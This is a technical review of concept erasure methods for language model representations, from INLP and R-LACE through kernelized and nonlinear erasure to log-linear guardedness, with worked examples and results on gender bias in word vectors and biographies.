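# Concept erasure after INLP: R-LACE, kernelized erasure and log-linear guardedness in the work of Yoav Goldberg and co-authors

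## From iterative projection to R-LACE (2018 to 2022)

Concept erasure methods edit the vectors inside a language model so that a classifier can no longer use them to predict a chosen property of the text, such as the gender of the person described or the part of speech of a word. They aim to change the vectors as little as possible otherwise. In 2022 and 2023, Yoav Goldberg of Bar-Ilan University, Shauli Ravfogel, Ryan Cotterell of ETH Zürich and several co-authors published three papers on the subject. The first introduced R-LACE, which addressed a weakness in INLP, an earlier method from Goldberg's group.

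A language model represents each word or text as a vector of numbers, called its representation. GloVe, a model from 2014, has one fixed vector for every word, while BERT, from 2018, computes a new vector for each passage. A linear classifier multiplies each number in the vector x by a learned weight and adds the results. This gives a score θᵀx, where θ is the vector of weights, and the sign of the score determines which of two classes the classifier predicts. Logistic regression converts the score into a probability and fits the weights to minimize the log loss, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct label. If the two classes are equally common, a classifier that ignores its input does best by always predicting 50%, which gives a log loss of ln 2, or about 0.69. After successful linear erasure, no linear classifier can achieve a lower loss than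 this.

Concept erasure usually uses an orthogonal projection, which deletes directions from the space. To delete the direction of a unit vector w, the projection subtracts from each vector x its component along w. The result, x − (wᵀx)w, is the vector perpendicular to w that is closest to x. The rank of an erasure is the number of directions it deletes.

One reason to erase a concept is fairness. In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Elazar and Goldberg (2018) discuss automated systems that set credit ratings or help with hiring and should ignore an applicant's race or gender. Another reason is to find out what information a model uses. If BERT predicts missing words much worse once part of speech is removed from its representations, it was presumably relying on part of speech.

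### What earlier methods left behind

Linear erasure began with *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* by Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016). They computed the difference between the two vectors in each of ten word pairs, such as *she* and *he*, and found that a single direction explained most of the variation among the differences. They then removed this "gender direction" from the vectors of words that ought to be neutral, such as *nurse*.

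Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, showed that the edit achieved little. They took the 1,000 most gender-biased words and sorted their edited vectors into two clusters without labels. The clusters still matched the words' original bias with 92.5% accuracy, compared with 99.9% before the edit. *Nurse* was no longer closer to *she* than to *he*, but was still near *receptionist* and *caregiver*.

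Training a network to hide the concept did not work reliably either. Elazar and Goldberg trained a text encoder against an adversary, a second network that learned to predict the race of a text's author from the encoder's output. The adversary ended at 49.0% accuracy, which is chance level. A new classifier with the same architecture, trained on the same data after the encoder was finished, reached 56.0%, so the encoder had hidden race from the adversary it was trained against but not from other classifiers.

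In *Null It Out*, Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) combined the two approaches by keeping the projection but letting trained classifiers choose the directions. Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) trains a linear classifier to predict the concept, then projects all representations onto that classifier's nullspace, the set of vectors that score zero under its weights. After the projection, those weights can no longer predict the concept. A new classifier can usually still find some signal along another direction, so INLP repeats both steps until no classifier beats guessing the majority class.

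INLP works, but it deletes many directions. On GloVe, the 2020 INLP paper ran 35 rounds to bring linear gender prediction from 100% down to 49.3%, and on BERT it used 300 classifiers. The damage is clearest in *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020), which used INLP to test what BERT relies on. Erasing coarse part-of-speech tags took 264 directions and lowered BERT's word-prediction accuracy from 94.12% to 61.92%. Deleting 264 random directions left accuracy at 89.65%, so the tags clearly mattered. For syntactic dependency labels, however, INLP deleted 738 of BERT's 768 directions. Accuracy fell to 7.05%, but deleting 738 random directions also lowered it to 12.31%, so it is hard to tell how much of the drop came from losing syntax.

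The INLP paper interpreted the many rounds as a sign that gender is spread over dozens or hundreds of directions. INLP may instead need many rounds because it picks poor directions to delete. Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, give a geometric reason to suspect this when the classifier is a support vector machine, the type INLP mostly used. This classifier maximizes the gap between two classes, so the points near the border largely determine its weights. Most points in each class lie farther from the border and have little influence on the weights, so the two groups can remain separated after the projection.

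### Erasure as a game

Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, posed the problem directly. Among all projections that delete k directions, which one leaves the best linear predictor worst off? For N representations xₙ with concept labels yₙ, they wrote it as a game:

min over θ, max over P:  Σₙ ℓ(yₙ, θᵀPxₙ)

One player chooses the weights θ to lower the loss ℓ, and the other chooses the projection P to raise it. The goal is a P under which even the best θ does no better than a constant guess. Neither player can then gain by changing its choice, since θ = 0 is already optimal for the predictor, and with θ = 0 no choice of P changes the loss. INLP, by contrast, solves only the predictor's half of the problem and then removes the resulting weight vector. The number k is set in advance, and the paper recommends the smallest k that maximizes the loss, to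 limit damage to the rest of the representation.

The allowed projections are difficult to optimize over because they do not form a convex set. The average of two projections is generally not a projection. In the plane, for example, averaging a matrix that deletes the horizontal component with one that deletes the vertical component gives a matrix that halves every vector and deletes neither component. A small gradient step from a projection will also normally land outside the set.

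R-LACE, short for Relaxed Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure, therefore enlarges the set to its convex hull, which contains all such averages. The hull is easiest to describe through Q = I − P, the matrix that keeps exactly the directions P deletes. In a space of D dimensions P has trace D − k and Q has trace k. The convex hull of the rank-k projections Q is the Fantope, which *Localized Functional Principal Component Analysis* (2015) defines as

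{ Q symmetric, all eigenvalues between 0 and 1, trace(Q) = k }.

A matrix in the interior of this set deletes directions partially. The algorithm starts from a random θ and a random P and proceeds as follows:

1. Hold P fixed and take a gradient step on θ that lowers the loss.
2. Hold θ fixed and take a gradient step on P that raises the loss, then average P with its transpose to keep it symmetric.
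3. Return to the Fantope. Compute the eigenvalues of Q, subtract the same number γ from each, and clip the results to lie between 0 and 1. A bisection search finds the γ for which they sum to k. The eigenvectors stay as they are.
4. After many repetitions of these steps, take the k leading eigenvectors of Q and build the exact projection that deletes them.

The final rounding step is essential. If a matrix only shrinks the gender direction to a tenth of its length, a predictor can recover all the information by multiplying its weight along that direction by ten. In practice the rounding changes little. In a GloVe run with k = 6, six eigenvalues were already close to 1 and the rest were close to 0.

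The alternating updates can oscillate around the solution, because P can delete only k directions and must restore an old one to remove a new one. Ravfogel and colleagues saw this happen. On GloVe they paused after every 1,000 batches, froze P, trained a new predictor until it converged, and recorded its loss on held-out development data. At the end they kept the P with the highest recorded loss. This check also guards against the failure of 2018, since it tests each projection against a newly trained predictor.

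The relaxed game is not convex–concave, although the paper treats it as such, so the convergence proofs for algorithms on that class of problems do not apply. The score θᵀPx is linear in P and the log loss is convex in the score, so for a fixed θ the loss is convex in P. The player who chooses P is trying to maximize the loss, and the theorems would need it to be concave in P. However, a convex function on the Fantope reaches its maximum at an extreme point, and the extreme points are exactly the rank-k projections, which is consistent with the nearly binary eigenvalues. The case for R-LACE is therefore empirical and rests on how well the selected projection does against new classifiers.

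### The case with an exact answer

For linear regression, where the concept is a number and the loss is the squared error, the game has a closed-form solution. Stack the representations as the rows of a matrix X and the concept values in a vector y, both centred at zero. The optimal projection deletes the single direction Xᵀy, the covariance between representation and concept:

P = I − (Xᵀy yᵀX) / (yᵀX Xᵀy)

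This P maps Xᵀy to zero, so for any weights θ the predictions XPθ are uncorrelated with y. The squared error is then ‖y‖² + ‖XPθ‖², which has a minimum of ‖y‖² at θ = 0. No other projection can make the minimum error larger, because θ = 0 gives an error of ‖y‖² under every projection.

INLP instead starts by deleting the direction of the best regression's weights, (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy, which generally differs from the direction of the covariance vector Xᵀy. Suppose each representation is the pair (y + n, n), where n is noise unrelated to y and has the same variance. The best regression recovers y perfectly by subtracting the second number from the first, so its weights are (1, −1). Deleting that direction leaves a representation proportional to y + 2n, from which a new regression can still explain a fifth of the variance in y. INLP therefore needs a second round, which removes the only remaining dimension.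 Deleting the covariance direction, (1, 0), takes one round and leaves n, which carries no information about y.

INLP's problem is how it chooses directions; iterating is harmless in itself. The 2022 paper also covers partial least squares, which finds the direction of greatest covariance with the concept. For this objective, the optimal erasure removes the k leading eigenvectors of XᵀyyᵀX, and INLP finds the same ones. With a single target y, the first is again Xᵀy. Ravfogel and colleagues found no closed-form solution for classification under log loss, so they relaxed the problem. *LEACE* supplied a closed form in 2023.

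### Results on word vectors and biographies

The experiments used GloVe and BERT, which were standard test beds at the time. For GloVe, the 2022 paper reused the INLP data. The earlier study had taken the 150,000 most common words and selected the 7,500 that lean furthest towards *he* and the 7,500 that lean furthest towards *she*, measured along the difference between the vectors for *he* and *she*. Because a direction in the space defines the labels, a linear classifier predicts them perfectly before any erasure.

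After R-LACE deleted one direction, linear classifiers predicted gender with close to 50% accuracy. INLP had not reached that level after deleting 20 directions, and deleting up to ten of the principal components used by Bolukbasi and colleagues made no significant difference. Removing the linear gender signal from these vectors therefore did not require dozens of deletions, contrary to the INLP paper's assumption. However, nonlinear classifiers still recovered gender with more than 90% accuracy.

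Removing a single direction also weakened stereotyped associations. One standard test measures how much closer male names are to words about mathematics than to words about art, compared with female names. The effect size fell from 1.57 to 0.80 with R-LACE, and to 1.10 when INLP removed one direction. The vectors' correlation with human judgments of word similarity barely changed, from 0.399 to 0.392.

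Ravfogel and colleagues also ran R-LACE on the raw pixels of small grey-scale photographs of faces, where the effect of a projection is visible. Removing one direction reduced the accuracy of detecting glasses or a smile to within a percentage point of always guessing the majority class. For glasses, the projection added something like dark lenses to every face. This still counts as erasure because the aim is to make faces with and without the feature indistinguishable, which can be done by adding the feature to every face or by removing it.

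The more practical test used the *Bias in Bios* dataset (De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues, 2019), which contains 397,340 short online biographies from 28 occupations, with gender labels inferred from pronouns. The task is to predict a person's occupation from the biography without its first sentence. Bias is measured by the true-positive-rate gap. For a given occupation, this is the share of women in that occupation whom the classifier identifies correctly, minus the same share for men. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that the gap follows existing gender imbalances in occupations, so a classifier can make them worse. Suppose 20% of surgeons are women, and a classifier recognizes 60% of the female surgeons and 80% of the male ones. Women then make up 16% of the surgeons it recognizes.

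The 2022 experiment represented each biography as a single vector from a frozen BERT (one not trained further on the task) and fitted a new occupation classifier after each erasure. The gap in the table is the root mean square over all occupations. The last column gives the correlation between an occupation's gap and its share of women.

| Representation | Gender accuracy | Occupation accuracy | True-positive-rate gap | Correlation with share of women |
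|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original BERT | 99.32% | 79.14% | 0.145 | 0.813 |
| R-LACE, 1 direction | 52.48% | 78.86% | 0.109 | 0.680 |
| R-LACE, 100 directions | 52.77% | 77.28% | 0.102 | 0.615 |
| INLP, 1 direction | 98.98% | 79.09% | 0.137 | 0.816 |
| INLP, 100 directions | 53.21% | 71.94% | 0.099 | 0.604 |

Always guessing the majority gender gives 53.52% accuracy, so R-LACE removed all linearly usable gender information by removing one direction, and this lowered occupation accuracy by 0.28 percentage points. INLP had to remove about 100 directions and lowered occupation accuracy by more than seven points.

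The erasure did much less to reduce unfairness. Gender prediction dropped to chance, but the true-positive-rate gap shrank by only a quarter and still tracked the share of women in each occupation. In a BERT model fine-tuned on occupations, removing one direction with R-LACE again lowered gender accuracy almost to chance, from 96.89% to 54.59%, but the gap moved only from 0.123 to 0.117, which is within the variation between runs. Adversarial training, the usual alternative, neither removed the gender information nor shrank the gap. The adversaries finished training below 55% accuracy, but new classifiers recovered gender more than 99% of the time. Ravfogel and colleagues concluded that the link between predicting gender and the gap "is not clear cut" and needs further study.

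The INLP paper already contained part of the explanation. A projection that hides gender across a whole dataset may leave it predictable within one occupation, such as nursing, and the true-positive-rate gap compares women and men within an occupation. Ravfogel and colleagues therefore trained each INLP classifier in their 2020 fairness experiments on the members of a single, randomly chosen class. Even so, they warned that hiding an attribute from a classifier does not in general satisfy the standard definitions of fairness. In the R-LACE paper, Ravfogel and co-authors ask practitioners to treat the method as preliminary research and to measure fairness separately in each setting where they apply it.

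## Kernelized erasure and the limits of nonlinear protection (2022 to 2026)

R-LACE (2022) hid gender from linear classifiers, but nonlinear ones still recovered it from GloVe vectors more than 90% of the time. In *Kernelized Concept Erasure* (2022), Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues tried to extend the method to nonlinear classifiers by using kernels, which let a linear method work with nonlinear features.

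Take vectors with two coordinates, where (1, 1) and (−1, −1) belong to one class and (1, −1) and (−1, 1) to the other. No straight line separates the classes. The product x₁x₂ does, because it equals 1 in one class and −1 in the other, but a linear classifier has no access to products. The degree-2 polynomial kernel κ(x, z) = (xᵀz + 1)² provides that access. Multiplying out the square shows that κ(x, z) is the ordinary dot product of Φ(x) and Φ(z), where

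Φ(x) = (1, √2x₁, √2x₂, x₁², x₂², √2x₁x₂).

An algorithm that uses its inputs only through dot products can therefore work in this six-dimensional feature space by replacing each dot product with κ, without computing Φ. Some feature spaces have infinitely many dimensions, including that of the RBF (or Gaussian) kernel, exp(−γ‖x − z‖²), which depends only on the distance between two vectors. The Laplace kernel is similar but uses the sum of the absolute differences between coordinates.

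### The R-LACE game in feature space

If the projection deletes a single direction w, a classifier with weights θ gives a vector z the score

θᵀz − (θᵀw)(wᵀz) / (wᵀw).

This formula contains only dot products, so a kernel can replace them. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that nothing is lost by restricting θ and w to weighted sums of the N training examples' features. Each player then chooses N weights, even if the feature space has infinitely many dimensions.

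The paper's formula for the exact game has a separate N × N matrix for every pair of examples, so evaluating the loss once takes on the order of N⁴ steps, which rules out training sets larger than a few hundred examples. But each matrix entry is a product of two kernel values, so the double sum over the matrix splits into two single sums, which reduces the number of steps to about N². The game is still difficult to solve because the set of allowed projections is not convex and the R-LACE relaxation needs explicit feature vectors.

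The Nyström approximation gives each example a short vector whose dot products approximate the kernel values. Using all N training examples as reference points would require a full eigendecomposition of the kernel matrix, with computation growing as N³. The paper uses 1,024 reference points, so computation grows only in proportion to N. R-LACE then runs as before on the resulting 1,024-dimensional vectors, and the paper again treats the relaxed game as convex–concave.

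This produces edited feature vectors, but most applications need edited word vectors, and an edited feature vector may not correspond to any word vector. In the example above, deleting the product coordinate from Φ(1, 1) leaves (1, √2, √2, 1, 1, 0), but no vector has x₁ = x₂ = 1 and x₁x₂ = 0. Ravfogel and colleagues therefore trained a "pre-image" network with two hidden layers to map each original vector x to an edited vector f(x). Its loss penalizes any difference between the features of f(x) and the projected features of x, and any component of f(x)'s features that remains along the deleted direction.

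### Testing the single-kernel hypothesis

The paper tests whether a single kernel captures the whole concept, so that erasing gender in that kernel's feature space would stop every nonlinear classifier from predicting it. It uses the gender-labeled GloVe vectors from the INLP study, split into 7,350 for training, 3,150 for development and 4,500 for testing. Before erasure, classifiers with any of the kernels predicted gender with more than 99% accuracy. The table gives their accuracy on the edited vectors, averaged over several settings of the erasing kernel.

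| Kernel used for erasure | Adversary with the same kernel and settings | Polynomial adversary with other settings | Linear adversary | Network with one hidden layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polynomial | 59% | 98% | 55% | 97% |
| RBF | 69% | 98% | 59% | 97% |
| Laplace | 75% | 98% | 61% | 97% |
| Linear | 54% | 98% | 54% | 97% |

Kernelized erasure gave partial protection against the kernel it was designed for and almost none against other nonlinear classifiers. The small network recovered gender equally well after linear erasure (the linear row) and nonlinear erasure, so the kernels added no protection against it. Combining several kernels did not help either.

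Ravfogel and colleagues explain that each kernel, and each setting of a kernel, defines a different feature map, and a projection removes only the information that is linearly available in one map's features. Suppose there are three coordinates, each independently 1 or −1 at random, and the class is the sign of x₁x₂x₃. Within each class, every coordinate averages zero, and so does every product of two different coordinates. Erasure with a degree-2 kernel therefore has nothing to remove, even though a classifier with a degree-3 kernel can predict the class perfectly.

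This cannot be the whole explanation, because the polynomial kernels in the study had degree 2 or 3. The degree-3 feature space contains every function available to the other polynomial kernels, so exact erasure there should have stopped adversaries using any of them. The approximations probably also contributed. In the 1,024-dimensional space, the projection always brought linear accuracy close to chance on the development data, yet adversaries with the same kernel did better on vectors from the pre-image network. The experiments also deleted only one direction. They are therefore stronger evidence against this implementation than against the hypothesis.

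Erasure weakened stereotyped associations. On a variant of the name-association test used for R-LACE, with scientific and artistic fields, the effect size fell from 1.56 to about 0.74. The drop was similar for every kernel, including the linear one, even though a small network could still recover gender 97% of the time. The vectors' correlation with human similarity judgments was 0.400 before erasure and at least 0.387 afterwards. On the BERT biographies, erasure with the RBF kernel lowered the accuracy of occupation prediction from 76.93% to 74.19%.

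Ravfogel and colleagues concluded that protection against a diverse set of nonlinear adversaries "remains an open problem."

### Whether general erasure is tractable

In *LEACE*, Nora Belrose, Ravfogel, Cotterell and their co-authors conjecture that no efficient method can stop every nonlinear adversary without destroying other information, unless one knows in detail how the data were generated. They reason that erasing a concept is probably at least as hard as extracting it. In the worst case, a representation could contain the concept in encrypted form, which no efficient algorithm could decode under standard cryptographic assumptions. Someone who knew how the data were generated could instead cut the link between the concept and the representation.

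The argument concerns the worst case, and the authors do not prove it. It also has limited relevance to practical protection, because an adversary without the key could not read the encrypted concept either. The danger would come from an adversary who has a key that the person doing the erasing lacks.

*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) examines the opposite case, where the distribution is known. If an edited representation Z contains no information about the concept A, it can retain at most H(X | A) of the information in the original X, which is the uncertainty about X that remains once A is known. Suppose one group consists of vectors a and b and the other of c and d, with the two vectors in each group equally likely. Mapping a and c to one output, and b and d to another, hides the group completely and preserves one bit, which is the maximum.

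The construction reaches this limit when the groups' distributions are the same up to relabelling. It also requires a finite set of possible vectors, none of which occurs in two groups. A vector then determines its group, and the method must identify the group before it can choose the right mapping. This fits the suspicion that erasing a concept is at least as hard as extracting it. With real embeddings, one has to estimate the distributions from samples, so the guarantee no longer holds exactly.

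### Removing quadratic information

A more modest goal is to protect against a larger but still limited family of classifiers. *Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features* (Quirke and Belrose, 2025) extends the theory of linear erasure to polynomials. Under the usual log loss, no polynomial classifier of degree N can beat a constant guess if and only if every product of up to N coordinates has the same average in all classes. For degree 2, this means that all classes have the same mean and covariance matrix.

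Their method, QLEACE, achieves this with the smallest average squared change to the data. It uses optimal transport, the theory of moving one distribution onto another with the least movement, to find a common mean and covariance and a separate linear map for each class. In one dimension, if two equally common classes have standard deviations of 1 and 3, it stretches one and shrinks the other until both have a standard deviation of 2. The guarantee covers only quadratic classifiers, and QLEACE would leave the example with the product of three coordinates unchanged.

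QLEACE also needs the class label of every example it edits, so it is unsuitable for new, unlabelled text. The separate map it applies to each class can also reveal the label. If it stretches one class and shrinks the other, for example, an extreme pixel value can only come from the stretched class. Quirke and Belrose trained image classifiers on edited CIFAR-10 images and measured the area under the learning curve, which is higher when the classes are harder to learn. Erasure raised it from 7.14 to 11.41 for a simple feedforward network but lowered it from 5.09 to 1.67 for ConvNeXt V2, a modern convolutional network, which means that the classes became much easier for ConvNeXt V2 to learn.

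The authors call this "backfiring." They also built a variant that applies the same projection to every example, so it cannot add label information, but it leaves some quadratic information behind. This variant also made learning slightly easier on ConvNeXt V2, with a score of 4.92, and the authors advise caution with all of their quadratic methods.

### Aiming for independence

The strongest goal is statistical independence between the edited representation and the concept, which would prevent any classifier from recovering the concept. The 2022 method fixes a feature map and then makes a linear edit in its feature space. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, point out that this protects only against linear classifiers in that space. Newer methods apply the kernel after the edit to measure the remaining dependence.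 They need no pre-image step because the edit already produces the final representation.

In *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025) introduce LEOPARD, which trains an orthogonal projection to make the distributions of the classes match. It compares them using Gaussian kernels, and the measured difference is zero only if the distributions are identical. LEOPARD works best after LEACE has removed the linear signal. On GloVe, a version that kept 125 of 300 dimensions reduced a neural network's accuracy at predicting gender to 51.8%, while the vectors' correlation with human similarity judgments fell from 0.70 to 0.64. The guarantee requires the true distributions to match exactly, but training only brings samples closer together.

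Obliviator, the method of Akbari and colleagues, replaces the projection with a series of neural encoders. It relies on the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which measures how strongly functions of the representation can vary together with functions of the concept. With a suitably rich kernel, HSIC is zero only under independence. Each round has two steps:

1. Train an encoder to lower the HSIC between its output and the concept, while keeping the output dependent on the original representation and, if labels exist, on the task.
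2. Find functions of the output that have no covariance with the concept in the kernel's feature space and preserve as much of the other information as possible. These become the input to the next round.

The process continues until none of several nonlinear classifiers does much better than chance. In the two main comparisons on BERT, the best earlier methods stopped 8 to 14 percentage points short of that level, while Obliviator reached it on all three datasets. The intermediate rounds show how much useful information is lost with each further step. On the *Bias in Bios* biographies, erasing gender from BERT's representations without using occupation labels also removes most of the occupation information. With occupation labels and representations from DeepSeek-LLM-7B, a larger language model, occupation accuracy falls only slightly.

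Akbari and colleagues infer that the trade-off reflects how a particular model entangles occupation and gender, and not necessarily a link between them in the world. Some trade-off is still unavoidable on this dataset because occupation and gender are correlated in it, so a representation that revealed every occupation perfectly would also reveal something about gender. The trade-off also worsened when the researchers made the concept more strongly correlated with the task in the data used for erasure.

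*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, October 2026) trains an encoder to produce the edited representation and a decoder to reconstruct the original from it. The decoder also receives the concept label, so reconstruction does not require the edited representation to encode the concept. The loss combines the reconstruction error with a penalty on the HSIC between the edited representation and the concept. Giving the decoder a different label converts a representation from one concept value to another.

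If reconstruction is perfect and the edited representation is independent of the concept C, the authors prove that it retains H(X | C) of the original information, the same maximum that *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* derives. The proof assumes that the concept is independent of everything else worth keeping, which is not true of gender and occupation in the biographies. In a simulation, small violations of this assumption caused only small losses.

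The table compares the methods on biographies represented by a frozen BERT, where chance level for gender is 53.5%. FaRM and KRaM are earlier methods that train a network to spread out the representations within each class. The first five rows are from Saillenfest and Lemberger, and the last three are approximate results from Simai and colleagues, so small differences between the two sets mean little.

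| Method | Gender accuracy | Occupation accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 99.4% | 80.0% |
| FaRM | 58.8% | 55.6% |
| KRaM | 56.4% | 51.4% |
| LEOPARD, 50 of 768 dimensions kept | 54.1% | 54.1% |
| LEOPARD, 150 of 768 dimensions kept | 55.9% | 65.5% |
| Obliviator, without occupation labels | 56% | 56% |
| Obliviator, with occupation labels | 56% | 61% |
| Autoencoder of Simai and colleagues, without occupation labels | 56% | 74% |

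Simai and colleagues attribute their method's advantage over Obliviator to its reconstruction term. Obliviator preserves information by maximizing HSIC, which can preserve what suits the chosen kernel rather than what is most informative about the original representation.

On these benchmarks, the newer methods largely achieve what the 2022 paper could not, since the nonlinear classifiers tested against them do little better than guessing. There is still no general guarantee, because independence is a property of the whole population and a low HSIC on a finite sample cannot establish it. Akbari and colleagues have to assume that any dependence is smooth enough to detect from a sample. An encrypted concept would violate that assumption, so these results do not settle the conjecture in *LEACE*.

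## Log-linear guardedness: what a later classifier can still recover (2022 to 2024)

After linear erasure, someone usually trains a classifier on the edited vectors for another purpose, such as predicting occupations from biographies. In *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2023) studied whether a log-linear classifier can still use a concept such as gender when no linear model can read it from the vectors. A log-linear model is a logistic regression when there are two classes. With more classes, it uses the softmax function, which exponentiates each class's score and divides by the sum. They found that a classifier with more than two classes can recover the erased concept, and that a two-class classifier can too unless the erasure meets a stricter condition than the usual one.

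### Information that a limited reader can use

The paper measures leakage with V-information, which Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, introduced. Choose a family V of allowed predictors. H_V(Z | X) is the lowest average log loss that any member of V can achieve when predicting Z from X, and H_V(Z) is the lowest loss achievable without X. The V-information is the difference:

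I_V(X → Z) = H_V(Z) − H_V(Z | X)

With base-2 logarithms, the unit is the bit. A concept that splits the data evenly in two has an entropy of 1 bit, so if a family can predict it perfectly, the V-information is 1 bit. V-information is never negative because members of the family must be able to ignore X, which a linear model does by setting its weights to zero. If V contains every possible function, V-information equals Shannon's mutual information, the standard measure of dependence. Mutual information is hard to estimate for high-dimensional vectors, but Xu and colleagues prove that V-information can be estimated reliably from samples when V is not too complex.

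A function h that edits representations ε-guards them against a concept Z, with respect to V, if

I_V(h(X) → Z) < ε.

Log-linear guardedness is the case where V contains the log-linear models. *LEACE* generalized the definition from log loss to other losses. *Representation Surgery* (2024), on steering language models, uses a version called affine guardedness. It points out that guarding may prevent a model from distinguishing toxic text from harmless text, but does not make the model write only harmless text.

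By the data-processing inequality, no computation on X can increase its mutual information with Z, but computation can increase its V-information about Z. The expectation about occupation classifiers therefore does not follow just because their output is computed from the guarded vectors. Xu and colleagues give the example of decrypting a message, which adds no Shannon information, because a reader with unlimited computing power could have recovered the text anyway, but helps every reader without that power. *Data Checklist* (2024) describes such processing as making existing information more usable.

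The inequality does hold for some restricted families. If feeding the first classifier's output into any second classifier from V always produces a predictor in V, the pair cannot outperform the best single member of V. Log-linear models lack this property because the first model's output passes through a nonlinear step before reaching the second.

### Four clusters

The four points from the kernel example, (±1, ±1), illustrate the problem. Each is now the center of a tight cluster of equal size, and the concept is again the sign of x₁x₂. Both concept classes have mean (0, 0), so every linear score has the same average in both. Log loss is convex in the score, so the average loss within a class is at least the loss at the average score. Logistic regression therefore cannot achieve a lower loss than predicting 50% for every vector, so the vectors are perfectly guarded.

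Suppose that a first classifier assigns each vector a label, and a second logistic regression takes only that label as input. The values below follow from the definitions, but Ravfogel and colleagues do not calculate them.

| What the logistic regression receives | V-information about the concept | Best accuracy of a linear rule |
|---|---|---|
| The vector itself | 0 bits | 75% |
| A label for the right or left half | 0 bits | 50% |
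| A label for the upper right corner or elsewhere | 0.31 bits | 75% |
| A label for one of the four quadrants | 1 bit | 100% |

The corner label comes from an ordinary binary classifier that tests whether x₁ + x₂ is greater than 1. A quarter of the data falls in the corner, and all of it has a positive product. Of the rest, one third has a positive product. Knowing the label therefore reduces the uncertainty about the product's sign from 1 bit to ¾ × 0.918 = 0.69 bits, so the label provides 0.31 bits of information.

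The two classifiers together assign a probability close to 1 in the corner and 1/3 everywhere else. A single logistic regression cannot make this prediction, because its probability would keep falling with distance from the corner. It would be lowest at (−1, −1), where the product is also positive. A sharp boundary would give the correct label a probability near 0 there, which the log loss penalizes heavily.

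The first classifier also leaks the erased information if it passes on a probability instead of a hard label. With the score x₁ + x₂ − 1, the logistic function gives probabilities of 0.73 at (1, 1), 0.05 at (−1, −1) and 0.27 at the other two points. The average is 0.39 when the product is positive and 0.27 when it is negative, so a second logistic regression can use the difference. *LEACE* notes in a footnote that, in the multiclass case, softmax probabilities can leak the erased information to another classifier stacked on top. Only the raw score is safe, because a linear function of a linear score is still linear.

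The October 2022 preprint stated the binary result without conditions. An undated abstract on Ravfogel's website, titled *Linear Guardedness and its Implications*, also states that in the binary case "an additional linear layer cannot recover the erased concept." This holds if the layer takes the raw score as input, but not if it takes labels or probabilities. The abstract published in July 2023 adds "under certain assumptions." The publisher's record lists two versions of the paper without explaining the revision.

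### The binary guarantee

The main assumption is that guardedness is defined against discretized log-linear models. Such a model computes the usual logistic probability and then rounds it, so that the more probable class gets 1 − δ and the other gets δ, where δ is a fixed number below ½. By Theorem 3.2, if h ε-guards the representations against this family, then the label predicted by any binary log-linear classifier trained on the guarded representations also has less than ε of V-information about the concept.

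The proof shows that stacking two such classifiers produces nothing new:

1. The first classifier divides the space with a hyperplane and outputs 0 on one side and 1 on the other. The proof assumes that no vector lies exactly on the hyperplane.
2. The second classifier turns 0 into one probability and 1 into another, and rounds both.
3. If both probabilities round to the same value, the pair is a constant predictor, which the family already contains.
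4. If they round to different values, the pair is a discretized classifier with the original hyperplane, possibly with its two classes swapped.

The best single member of the family therefore does at least as well as the best pair, and the data-processing inequality holds in this case.

The four clusters do not contradict the theorem, because they are not guarded against discretized models. The loss of a discretized model depends only on how often it is right. If the best linear rule has accuracy a and the best constant guess has accuracy a₀, the V-information works out as

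(a − a₀) × log₂((1 − δ)/δ).

On the clusters, a is 75% and a₀ is 50%, which gives 0.79 bits for δ = 0.1. To guard against discretized models, an erasure method must ensure that no linear rule is more accurate than a constant guess. R-LACE aims only to prevent linear models from achieving a lower log loss.

Under the stricter condition, suppose the concept splits the data evenly and no linear rule is right more than 50% of the time. The two classes then have the same distribution along every direction, since any difference would let some threshold classify more than half the data correctly. By the Cramér–Wold theorem, the two full distributions are identical, so no classifier, linear or not, can recover the concept. For an evenly split concept, Theorem 3.2 is therefore informative mainly when the erasure is imperfect and ε is above zero.

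### More than two classes

Theorem 3.4 covers later classifiers with several classes. If hyperplanes divide the space into regions, and all examples within each region have the same concept value, a softmax classifier with one class per region can reveal the concept almost completely. For an evenly split concept, the V-information can be as close to 1 bit as desired.

The paper constructs the classifier explicitly. Let θₖ be the vector perpendicular to hyperplane k, and let ιⱼ(k) be 1 or −1 depending on the side on which region j lies. The weights for class j are α Σₖ ιⱼ(k)θₖ, where α is a positive number. For a vector x in region j, the score of class j exceeds the score of another class m by

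α Σₖ (ιⱼ(k) − ιₘ(k)) θₖᵀx.

A term is zero if the two regions lie on the same side of hyperplane k and positive if they lie on opposite sides. At least one hyperplane separates any two different regions, so the sum is positive. The ratio of the two probabilities is the exponential of this difference, and it grows without bound as α increases. (The printed proof gives the limit as 1, which is the limit of the correct class's probability, not of the ratio.) A second classifier then only has to learn which regions go with which concept value.

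For the four clusters, the hyperplanes are the two axes and the weight vectors point at the four corners. At (1, 1), the matching class has a score of 2α, its two neighbours 0 and the opposite class −2α. With α = 3, the matching class gets a probability of 99.5%. One class per region is sufficient, but fewer are sometimes enough. Here three classes are enough if the softmax divides the plane into diagonal stripes, because both clusters whose coordinates have a negative product lie in the middle stripe.

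A softmax classifier followed by a logistic regression is a neural network with one hidden layer. Such networks had already recovered gender from GloVe vectors after linear and kernelized erasure. Theorem 3.4 shows that the hidden layer can be a classifier that someone trains on the guarded vectors before passing on its predicted labels. The theorem's conditions are easier to meet on a finite dataset than they look, because enough hyperplanes can isolate almost every example. The result is a practical concern only if a few regions separate the concept and the same regions work on new data.

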